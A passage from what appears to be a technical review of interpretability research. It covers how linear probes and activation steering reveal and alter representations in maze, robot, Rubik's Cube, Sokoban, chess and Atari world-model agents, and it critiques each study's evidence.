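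To add a connection, the researchers set its feature at every semicolon to the highest value observed. To remove one, they set the feature to zero. They tried 200 mazes per connection and counted an intervention as successful if the model then took the right path for the altered maze. Adding connections worked more often than removing them. In the model with learned positions, adding worked in 35% of cases and removing never did, but that comparison isn't fair because the mazes used for removal had more connections than any in the model's training data, and the model couldn't handle them even before the intervention.

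Spies and colleagues suggest that the models rely more on the presence of a connection than on its absence. There are other possible explanations. After a removal, later layers might still get information about the connection from the tokens for its two squares, which the intervention did not change. Adding a connection puts its feature at every semicolon, whereas a real connection has only one semicolon, so the added signal may be unusually strong.

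Earlier attempts to steer maze models with linear probes failed. Spies and colleagues think they failed because a probe's direction can mix the specific feature with the general one, so moving along it changes both. We saw the same problem in the toy example, where moving along the best direction for reading an object also changed its position.

### Reading a robot's surroundings

Vision-language-action models turn camera images and a written instruction into robot movements. OpenVLA, for example, combines an image encoder with the language model Llama 2, has 7 billion parameters, and learned from nearly a million robot demonstrations.

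Lu, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Probing a Vision-Language-Action Model for Symbolic States*, studied a vision-language-action model fine-tuned for ten simulated tasks, all of which involve putting a black bowl on a plate. They recorded 50 successful episodes and labelled every frame with facts about objects ("the bowl is on the plate") and actions ("the robot has grasped the bowl"). Linear probes, tested on separate episodes, were more than 90% accurate at most of the 33 layers and clearly less accurate at the first. The researchers did not find the pattern they had expected, with facts about objects in earlier layers and facts about actions in later ones.

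They blame the lack of variety in their data. Apart from the two bowls, every object started in the same place in all ten tasks, and the robot always moved a bowl to the plate. With so little variation, 90% accuracy is almost no evidence of what OpenVLA learned from imitation. Accuracy is also a poor measure here. They discarded facts that were true in fewer than 1% or more than 99% of training frames but didn't balance the rest, so some of the high scores may only reflect how rare a fact is. They report no interventions and no probes on the raw image or on an untrained network.

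*Progress Probes P²* (Bhardwaj, Duan and colleagues, 2026) compares another robot model, π0.5, with a more useful baseline, the image-and-text model it builds on, PaliGemma. The researchers trained linear probes on 300 successful simulated runs to predict how much of a task remained, from 1 at the start to 0 at the end. On new successful runs, R² was 0.83 for π0.5 and 0.69 for the same kind of probe on PaliGemma. Much of the signal was therefore available without any training on robot actions. The rest probably comes from training on robot actions, although π0.5 had also been trained on these particular tasks.

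Bhardwaj and colleagues used the probe to raise an alarm when a robot falls behind schedule. On six tasks with a real robot, the probe's area under the ROC curve for detecting failure was 0.78 overall, ranging from 0.92 for moving an open bag of sweets to 0.26 for pouring coffee beans, which is worse than guessing. They didn't change the activations, so we don't know whether the robot model uses its estimate of progress.

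### A probe that depends on the planned action

The probes discussed so far measure the present state, but a robot also has to predict the effects of its movements. Jeong, Choi and colleagues (2026) argue in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis for Vision-Language-Action Models* that the direction that predicts a future quantity depends on the planned action.

A small example shows why. Suppose an activation (h, g) stores a mug's height h and whether the robot is holding it, with g = 1 for yes and 0 for no. If the robot raises its gripper by d, the mug's height afterwards is

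h + gd = (h, g) · (1, d).

The activation is the same for every plan, but the direction we need is (1, 0) if the gripper stays still and (1, 2) if it rises by two units. A probe with a fixed direction could read the gripper's current height perfectly and still predict its future height incorrectly.

In the general version, the future value is λ(x) · γ(u), where λ(x) is the activation in physical state x and γ(u) is a probe direction calculated from the signature of the planned movements u. The signature is a list of numbers that includes the total of each command and terms for their order. Order matters because a robot that turns and then drives ends up somewhere different from one that drives and then turns. Jeong and colleagues prove that, for a broad class of physical systems and under certain regularity conditions, some representation with enough dimensions allows such probes to predict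 several quantities to any desired accuracy. The theorem doesn't show that training will produce this representation, so an experiment is needed to test whether it does.

They tested OpenVLA-OFT, a variant of OpenVLA that plans eight movements at a time, on one simulated task with two mugs and two plates. At 404 points in the recorded episodes, they ran 32 slightly different plans from the same state and measured where the mugs ended up. On held-out episodes, R² for the mugs' heights was:

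| Prediction | White mug | Yellow-and-white mug |
|---|---|---|
| Current height, fixed probe | 0.956 | 0.965 |
| Height after the plan, fixed probe | 0.636 | 0.620 |
| Height after the plan, with action-dependent part | 0.946 | 0.959 |

For changes in the mugs' positions, the action-dependent probes had an R² of 0.90 to 0.98. Probes that assumed a plan has the same effect in every state reached 0.80 to 0.95, and neural networks improved on the action-dependent probes by at most about 0.03. Probes that ignored the plan still reached 0.66 to 0.91, because each of the 32 plans was a variation on the model's own plan, which the activations already determine. The comparisons don't include the raw image or an untrained network, so we can't tell how much of the result depends on what the model learned.

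Jeong and colleagues also tried steering. They moved the last-layer activation along different directions, by the same distance each time, and ran the resulting plans in the simulator. The numbers below are median effects in millimetres over 20 states, where a positive number means the change they wanted:

| Direction | Raise white mug | Raise yellow-and-white mug | Move white mug towards its plate |
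|---|---|---|---|
| Action-dependent probe, adjusted for the action head | +12.9 | +11.2 | +11.9 |
| Action-dependent probe, unadjusted | +2.1 | +5.5 | +7.6 |
| Fixed probe | −2.2 | −2.1 | −11.3 |
| Random | −0.6 | −1.0 | −1.8 |

The action head is the small network that turns the last activations into movements. For the first row, the researchers calculated which change in the activation would make the head produce a plan with a better predicted outcome. Across seven quantities, moving along this direction gave a steady increase at 138 of 140 states. The fixed probe read the mug's height very well, but pushing along its direction slightly lowered the mug.

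This is another case where the best direction for reading is a bad one for steering. However, the direction that steers successfully doesn't show that the model uses its own representation of the mug's height. The intervention is at the last layer, with only the action head after it, and it works by finding activations that make the head output a suitable plan. That could succeed even if the model had no representation of height, as long as the probe correctly predicted what each plan would do. Interventions in earlier layers would be a better test.

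The steering also had only a small effect. When the researchers repeated it over six consecutive plans, the gripper ended 9 cm from the white mug instead of 11.8 cm. Steering towards the other mug brought the gripper a few centimetres closer to that mug, but the robot still headed for the white one first.

### A past frame that adds almost nothing

MemoryDT has to retain information about an object that is no longer in view. Some robot models also receive past camera frames, and *Present but Not Remembered* (Liao and Cao, 2026) tested what the models do with them. It mainly tested Octo, a model with 27 million parameters that receives the current frame and the previous one. The tests used 250 pairs of frames from recorded robot demonstrations.

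A linear probe could predict the content of the previous frame from the activations at that frame's positions, with an R² of 0.389. But consecutive frames look almost the same, so the probe might only be detecting content the two frames share. Liao and Cao therefore predicted the previous frame from the current one and trained new probes on what was left over. Across 81 versions of the probe, R² never exceeded 0.019. A larger Octo model gave 0.015, and CronusVLA, which has a different design, gave −0.011, slightly worse than always predicting the average.

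They then replaced the activations for Octo's previous frame with those from another episode and measured how much the planned movement changed, after subtracting the model's random variation. They did this with the current frame intact and with it blacked out:

| Layer | Effect with current frame intact | Effect with current frame black |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.356 | 0.481 |
| 4 | 0.087 | 0.141 |
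| 6 | 0.045 | 0.040 |
| 11 | 0.000 | 0.000 |

Liao and Cao's results support a weaker claim than their conclusion that Octo uses the past only as a fallback when it can't see the present. At layer 0, replacing the past frame with one from a different scene had a considerable effect even when the current frame was intact, although such an unnatural input might itself disrupt the model. Blacking out the current frame increased the effect, but this increase disappeared by layer 6. Preventing the model from attending to the past frame gave a similar result, with a small effect remaining in later layers.

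A probe could still read the past frame from those later layers, with an R² above 0.30. Either the model had already taken the information it uses from those positions, or it does not use what remained there. The probe can't distinguish these cases. CronusVLA responded differently to the blackout. Replacing its past frame had less effect when the current frame was black (0.036) than when it was intact (0.050), even though its activations also contained almost no information unique to the past frame.

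The training data may explain this result. In the demonstrations, the current frame is nearly always enough to choose the next movement, so imitating them rarely requires a model to store anything else. A search for pairs where something had blocked the view found only 3 candidates out of 250. In MemoryDT's corridor, by contrast, a model can't reproduce the recorded turns without remembering the instruction. Octo might still keep a more abstract record of the past, such as how far a task has progressed, but these probes would miss it because they tested only for the content of the previous frame. Testing whether a robot model can represent a remembered instruction as a direction would require training it on tasks where the instruction disappears before the robot has to act on it.

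## Models trained by reward, and world models built for them

An imitation model only has to represent what its demonstrations require, but an agent trained by reward can develop any representation that increases its reward. Most reward-trained agents start from a network already trained on text, images or recorded solutions, so a high probe score after reward training doesn't show which stage of training produced the representation. Finding out requires probing the same model before and after reward training, and few studies do this.

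### Rubik's Cube models before reward training

*Better World Models Can Lead to Better Post-Training Performance* (Gupta, Leslie and colleagues, 2025) trained transformers to solve two sizes of Rubik's Cube, with 24 and 54 coloured squares. Each training sequence gives the colours of a scrambled cube, then the moves of a shortest solution. It doesn't show the colours after each move, so a model has to work them out to keep track of the cube.

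The researchers compared three ways of preparing models for reward training. Some models learned only to predict the next move. Others first learned to predict every square's colour after a series of random moves, and then learned solutions. A third group learned both tasks at once. The reward training used group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), in which the model makes several attempts at each cube. An attempt earns 1 if it solves the cube and 0 otherwise, and training makes the moves in successful attempts more likely.

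Before the reward training, linear probes predicted the colour of each square. They were more accurate on models that had learned to predict colours, partly because that training had already used a linear classifier to read the same colours from the last layer, as a probe does. More usefully, probes could still read the colours after the models had moved on to learning solutions.

The researchers then replaced the represented cube with another that was equally far from solved but shared no good next move with it. They removed the probe directions for the old colours and added those for the new ones until the probes' outputs matched the new cube. Models with colour training more often chose a good move for the new cube. This suggests that they rely more on the represented colours, but more accurate probes also make more accurate edits, so the difference may partly reflect probe accuracy. The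 paper also doesn't compare these edits with edits along random directions, which would have been useful because the small cube has only nine possible moves.

### Does a better probe score predict a bigger gain?

To test whether tracking the cube helps reward training, Gupta and colleagues trained 41 models for each cube size, varying only the amount of colour pretraining. They compared each model's average probe accuracy over the last four layers with the number of percentage points that GRPO added to its success rate. The table divides the models into six groups, from the lowest probe accuracy to the highest:

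| Probe accuracy | Average gain, small cube | Average gain, large cube |
|---|---|---|
| Group 1 (lowest) | 0.6 | 5.6 |
| Group 2 | 9.4 | 4.7 |
| Group 3 | 17.5 | 4.9 |
| Group 4 | 20.6 | 5.2 |
| Group 5 | 22.3 | 5.7 |
| Group 6 (highest) | 23.9 | 6.0 |

Across all 41 models, the correlation between probe accuracy and gain was 0.80 on the small cube and 0.35 on the large one. Without the seven models in the lowest group, the correlations were 0.94 and 0.84.

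On the small cube, leaving those models out hardly affects the conclusion. They solved at most 2% of cubes before GRPO, so GRPO had very few successes to reinforce. The rank correlation, which compares only the order of the models, was 0.96 even with them included.

On the large cube, most of the result comes from excluding the weakest models. Those models gained more than the next three groups. The model with no colour pretraining gained 6.4 points, slightly more than the most heavily pretrained model, which gained 6.1. The researchers explain that weak models had more room to improve. That is plausible, but it is the opposite of the reason given for excluding the weakest models on the small cube, and the researchers seem to have arrived at it after seeing the results. Even among the remaining groups, the average gain varies by only 1.3 points.

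A simpler measure, the model's success rate before GRPO, also predicts the gain. The correlation between the two is about 0.99, calculated from the success rates that the paper reports for the small cube. Colour pretraining raises probe accuracy, success rate and gain together, so we can't tell whether reward training works better because the model represents the cube.

The paper gives some evidence about which models benefit from reward training. It reports no probe scores after GRPO, so it gives no evidence about whether reward improves the representation of the cube or changes the directions in that representation. In a longer experiment on the large cube, colour pretraining raised the success rate from 14.7% to 23.5%, and GRPO then raised it to 27.9%.

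### What changes during reward training

In *RL Teaches VLMs Where to Attend but Not How to Perceive*, Zhang, Liao and colleagues (2026) probed a model throughout reward training. They used GRPO to train Qwen2.5-VL-3B, which takes images and text as input, on four tasks. One was Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes onto targets. The model's success rate on Sokoban rose from 13% to 80%. At 11 points in training, the researchers fitted probes to answer simple questions about an image, such as how many boxes it shows.

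In Sokoban, probe accuracy rose from 47.9% to 63.6% at layer 17 of the language model and from 46.4% to 60.7% at layer 35. At the output of the image encoder, which feeds the language model, it stayed between 20.7% and 23.6%. All these percentages are multiples of 1/140, which suggests a test set of only 140 images. Each score would then have a standard error of about 4 points, so the increases in the language model are probably real, but their size is uncertain.

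The information was present at the encoder despite the low score there, since the language model has no other view of the image, but it was harder for the probe to extract. Reward training seems to have made the language model better at extracting it. Consistent with this, making the original model's later layers attend more to the image reproduced part of the improvement on such questions without any training. Imitating 2,400 expert trajectories per task did not improve the answers.

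These probes had a hidden layer, so the study doesn't show that reward created or strengthened any linear direction. The study would be easy to repeat with linear probes.

Other comparisons also suggest that reward training mostly reuses features the model already has. *Why Does Reinforcement Learning Generalize?* (2026) compared a language model's features after reinforcement learning and after supervised fine-tuning. Fine-tuning created many new features, while reinforcement learning largely preserved the original ones. Tsatsos's reward-trained checkpoints fit this pattern too, but they had barely changed, so Tsatsos draws no conclusion about reinforcement learning from them.

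Oh, Park and colleagues (2026), in *The Low-Rank Structure of VLA Reinforcement Learning*, found a more specific version of this pattern in robot controllers. These models produce a movement by starting with random noise and removing it in a few steps. Small modules scale and shift the activations according to which step the model is on. The researchers took models trained by reward and restored some of the weights to their earlier values. On the ManiSkill benchmark, the success rates for the model π0.5 were:

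| Weights that keep their reward training | Success rate |
|---|---|
| None | 42.2% |
| All | 89.1% |
| Only the step modules | 87.5% |
| Only the attention and MLP layers | 49.4% |

The step modules receive only the step number, so they apply the same scaling and shift whatever the robot sees or is instructed to do. They can change how the rest of the network uses a distinction it already makes, such as between a key and a ball, but they can't add the information needed to make a new one. Most of what π0.5 learned from reward was therefore not a new representation of its surroundings. This doesn't hold for GR00T N1.5, where the step modules alone reached 61.3%, compared with 90.3% for the fully trained model and 54.4% before reward training.

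Oh and colleagues also built linear probes from the directions in which reward training changed these shifts. Even in the models before reward training, the probes predicted whether an attempt would succeed with an area under the ROC curve of 0.74 to 0.996. Probes trained on shuffled labels scored about 0.5. This again suggests that the relevant directions already existed.

### A Sokoban agent trained only by reward

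*Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (Bush, Chung and colleagues, 2025) studies an agent that learned only from reward. The agent is a recurrent convolutional network, not a transformer. It stores 32 numbers for each square of an 8 × 8 Sokoban board in each of its three layers, and updates them three times before every move. The design therefore gives each square its own activation, whereas a transformer that reads moves or text may have to store a whole board in one vector.

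The researchers looked for two features of every square: the direction from which the agent will next step onto it, and the direction in which the agent will next push a box off it. Each is labeled up, down, left, right or never. The labels depend on what the agent does later in the episode, so an accurate probe has to decode the agent's plans rather than the current board.

The probes were linear and used only the 32 numbers for each square. They did far better than probes on the raw observation of the same square. That baseline is quite weak, because the observation of a single square doesn't include the walls and boxes around it, while the network's convolutions bring in information from nearby squares even before training. When the probes also took the eight neighbouring squares as input, the baseline improved considerably and the results for the agent's probes hardly changed. An untrained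 copy of the network would have been a fairer comparison.

The interventions are more convincing. Bush and colleagues designed levels with a short route and a long route, where the agent normally takes the short one. They added the probe's "never" direction to squares on the short route, and the direction for the appropriate movement at the start of the long one. The intervention succeeded if the agent then solved the level by the long route. They tested 200 levels for each feature and repeated the experiment with random directions of similar length:

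| What they changed | Directions | Layer 1 | Layer 2 | Layer 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The agent's route | From the probe | 94.6% | 90.1% | 98.8% |
| The agent's route | Random | 33.7% | 29.8% | 27.8% |
| A box's route | From the probe | 56.2% | 72.7% | 80.6% |
| A box's route | Random | 31.5% | 30.9% | 4.1% |

The success of random directions had a standard deviation of up to 38 points across five sets, so a single random direction would be a poor comparison. The probe's directions did better in every case, and they produced a specific new route over a whole episode, not just a different next move. This is good evidence that the agent uses linear representations of its plans.

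The plans also improve when the agent has more time. When the researchers made it wait five steps before moving, the probes' predictions of its later behaviour became steadily more accurate. Across checkpoints from the first 50 million steps of training, the more accurately the probes decoded the agent's plans, the more additional levels it solved when given the extra time.

### Leela's representation of future moves

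Leela Chess Zero is a chess engine that combines a neural network with a search through possible continuations. Several studies examine only the network, which chooses a move without external search. It is a transformer with 15 layers and 768 dimensions that treats each square of the board as a position in a sequence.

Leela learns from games it plays against itself, but its training is closer to imitation than "self-play" suggests. The part that chooses moves learns to match how often a search considered each move. Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024), in *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, note that the version they studied learned from searches by an earlier network. If this version looks ahead, it may have learned to do so by copying the decisions of a program that does.

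The researchers selected about 22,500 puzzles that Leela solves and a weaker network doesn't. In each one, Leela makes the first and third moves and its opponent makes the second. The researchers made a small change to the board that spoiled the first move but barely affected the weaker network's output. They then ran Leela on the original board but replaced one square's activation with the one from the altered board.

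At layer 10, swapping the information stored at the square where the third move would end reduced the log-odds of the correct first move by 1.88 on average, enough to lower a probability of 50% to 13%. Swapping the most influential other square, excluding the altered square and the one where the first move ends, reduced the log-odds by 0.55 on average. Information stored at the destination of a future move therefore affects the current choice.

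The researchers also trained a probe to predict where the third move would end. If the first move ends at square t, the score for each candidate square y is

score(y) = (U h_y) · (V h_t) + c,

where h_y and h_t are the two squares' activations, U and V are learned matrices, and c is a constant. After layer 12, this probe was right 92% of the time, compared with 15% on an untrained copy of the network.

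The probe is bilinear rather than linear because it multiplies two activations together. For a fixed h_t, it is a linear probe on h_y with the direction UᵀVh_t, but this direction changes from one position to the next, as the action-dependent directions did in the robot models. The result shows that a simple relation between two activations identifies the third move, but not that "the third move ends here" has one direction shared by all positions.

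Cruz (2025), in *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks*, extended these experiments to the fifth and seventh moves. Cruz calls the probes linear in the main text but describes a bilinear probe in the implementation details. Accuracy fell for more distant moves, and for the seventh it was only slightly higher than with an untrained network. The probes could also predict the opponent's future moves, but swapping the squares where those moves ended had little effect by itself on Leela's choice.

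Leela also seems to evaluate alternative lines of play. Cruz found about 600 positions where it rated two first moves about equally. Disrupting the square where one line's third move would end often made Leela more likely to play the other line.

### A correct move that later layers override

A network's final output can contradict a correct plan that the network represents and uses. Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025), in *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, read a top-ranked move from each of Leela's layers by leaving out the later layers' contributions. They collected 8,648 "forgotten puzzles", in which the correct move ranked first at an earlier layer but not in the full network's output.

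Leela still represented the later moves of the correct solution in these puzzles. The same kind of bilinear probe reached 79% accuracy, compared with 90% on puzzles that Leela solved. The effects of swapping activations followed a similar pattern but were smaller. The paper describes the future moves as linearly decodable, but this probe doesn't establish that either.

In 87.3% of forgotten puzzles, the solution involves a sacrifice, and Leela usually chooses a quieter move. The researchers suspected that its later layers favour safe play. To test this, they used an older chess program's formulas to measure how much a move affects features such as threats and king safety. They then calculated the direction of change in Leela's activations that would make it choose moves that did less to reduce the opponent's threats, and averaged this direction over ordinary positions.

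Moving the activations along this direction at layer 13 raised the share of puzzles solved in a general set of 10,000 from 88.6% to about 92.4%. At the best strength, Leela solved 519 puzzles it had failed before and failed 129 it had solved. Fifty random directions had much less effect. Moving along the original direction also recovered 71.7% of the forgotten puzzles, but the comparison with random directions covers only the general set.

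This is good evidence that a preference for safer moves contributes to the errors, but not that Leela represents safety as that direction. Sandmann and colleagues calculated the direction from its effect on the output, so we should expect it to change the output. Directions for some other chess concepts also improved the results, though the safety-related ones had the largest and most consistent effects.

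The preference doesn't seem to come from a badly chosen training target. When the researchers ran Leela's training search on the forgotten puzzles, an average of 93.1% of its visits went to the correct move, so training on these positions would have favoured the solution. Leela probably learned a preference that works in ordinary games and applied it to unusual positions where it fails. A probe may therefore identify an agent's plan correctly and still predict the wrong action.

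### World models for Atari games

Some agents practise inside a world model, a network that learns to predict what the environment will show next. In *What Do World Models Learn in RL?*, Zhang (2026) probed two world models, IRIS and DIAMOND, on the Atari games Breakout and Pong. IRIS compresses each frame into 16 tokens and uses a transformer to predict the tokens that follow. DIAMOND generates the next frame by removing noise from an image, and isn't a transformer. Both mainly learn to predict what comes next, so they provide little evidence about the effects of reward.

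In Breakout, the player moves a paddle to bounce a ball at a wall of bricks. The best linear probes had these values of R²:

| Source | Ball, horizontal | Ball, vertical | Paddle | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raw pixels | −1.31 | −0.48 | 0.999 | 1.000 |
| Untrained model | −1.21 | −1.22 | −1.14 | −1.18 |
| IRIS | 0.85 | 0.58 | 0.999 | 1.000 |
| DIAMOND | 0.81 | 0.57 | 1.000 | 1.000 |

A linear probe can read the paddle and the score almost perfectly from the pixels, so the results for those two aren't evidence about the world models. The ball's position is more informative, but IRIS's image compressor already gives an R² of 0.83 for its horizontal position, and the transformer raises this to only 0.85. The transformer may contribute more to features that depend on several frames, such as the ball's speed, which Zhang didn't test.

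The probes on raw pixels and on the untrained model had negative R² scores. Always predicting the average would have scored about zero, so these probes must have overfitted. Their scores therefore don't show that the ball is hard to find in the pixels.

DIAMOND provides a clear example of a representation that a linear probe misses. In one of its later stages, a linear probe predicted the ball's horizontal position with an R² of −0.27, while a nonlinear probe reached 0.91.

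To test whether IRIS uses these directions, Zhang added increasing multiples of each one to the activations at layer 5 and measured how much the predicted probabilities changed. The correlation between the size of the push and the size of the change was about 0.97, which the paper takes as confirmation that the model uses the representations. But we would expect a similar result for almost any direction. For a small push of size α along a direction v, the change in the probabilities, measured by KL divergence, is approximately

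½ α² vᵀFv,

where F records how sensitive the output is to each direction. Unless the output ignores v completely, a larger push produces a larger change. If we try evenly spaced values of α from zero upwards, the correlation between α and α² is itself about 0.97. The reported correlation is therefore what we would expect even if v had nothing to do with the ball.

The paper does not compare against random directions or check that the push moves the ball sideways in the predicted frame. It reports only the amount of change, which was 0.002 for the ball and 0.033 for the paddle at the largest push.

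### A language model navigating a grid

In *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) studied GPT-OSS-20B, an open-weight reasoning model from OpenAI. They gave it a complete text map of a gridworld, and it reasoned in writing before choosing one move towards a goal. They probed its activations just before and just after the reasoning. They tested only the finished model, so they can't separate the effects of reward from those of earlier training.

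Their probes received an activation along with the coordinates of a cell, and predicted whether the cell contained the agent, the goal, a wall or open space. On 11 × 11 grids, before any reasoning, a nonlinear probe was 75.7% accurate and a linear one 39.1%. The researchers conclude that the model encodes the map nonlinearly, but the design of the linear probe can't support this. Its score for "goal" at cell (x, y) has the form

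w · h + ax + by + c,

where h is the activation, and w, a, b and c are the same for every grid. The activation adds the same amount to the score of every cell, so it can't affect which cell has the highest score. That is always a corner or an edge, wherever the goal really is. The linear probe would fail even if each cell's contents had a perfect direction of their own. A fair test would train a separate linear probe for each cell, as researchers did for Othello and the Rubik's Cube.

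The nonlinear probes show that the activations contain a rough map. They usually identified the agent's and the goal's cells correctly, but often gave neighbouring cells the same label. Even on 15 × 15 grids, their best guesses for the agent and the goal were each less than two steps from the true position on average. Their predictions of walls were much less precise.

After the model had reasoned, the nonlinear probe's overall accuracy fell from 75% to 60%. But a small transformer trained to decode the model's plan got better at predicting the next action, with accuracy rising from 41.5% before reasoning to 66.5% afterwards. For sequences of five or more actions, it did better before reasoning, though it got only 7.3% of five-action sequences completely right. The improvement for the next action isn't surprising, because the model has usually worked out its move by the end of the reasoning.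 The comparison between the two maps is more useful, since it shows that a probe's result can depend heavily on when we take the activation.

Arghal and colleagues also swapped in activations from runs where the agent or the goal was in a different cell. Doing this at a single layer, at the positions they had probed, did not change the model's choice of action. The choice changed only when they swapped the activations at every layer, and only at the map's tokens or the token just before the action. The model may therefore get its information directly from the map's tokens, in which case it might never use the rough map that the probes found.
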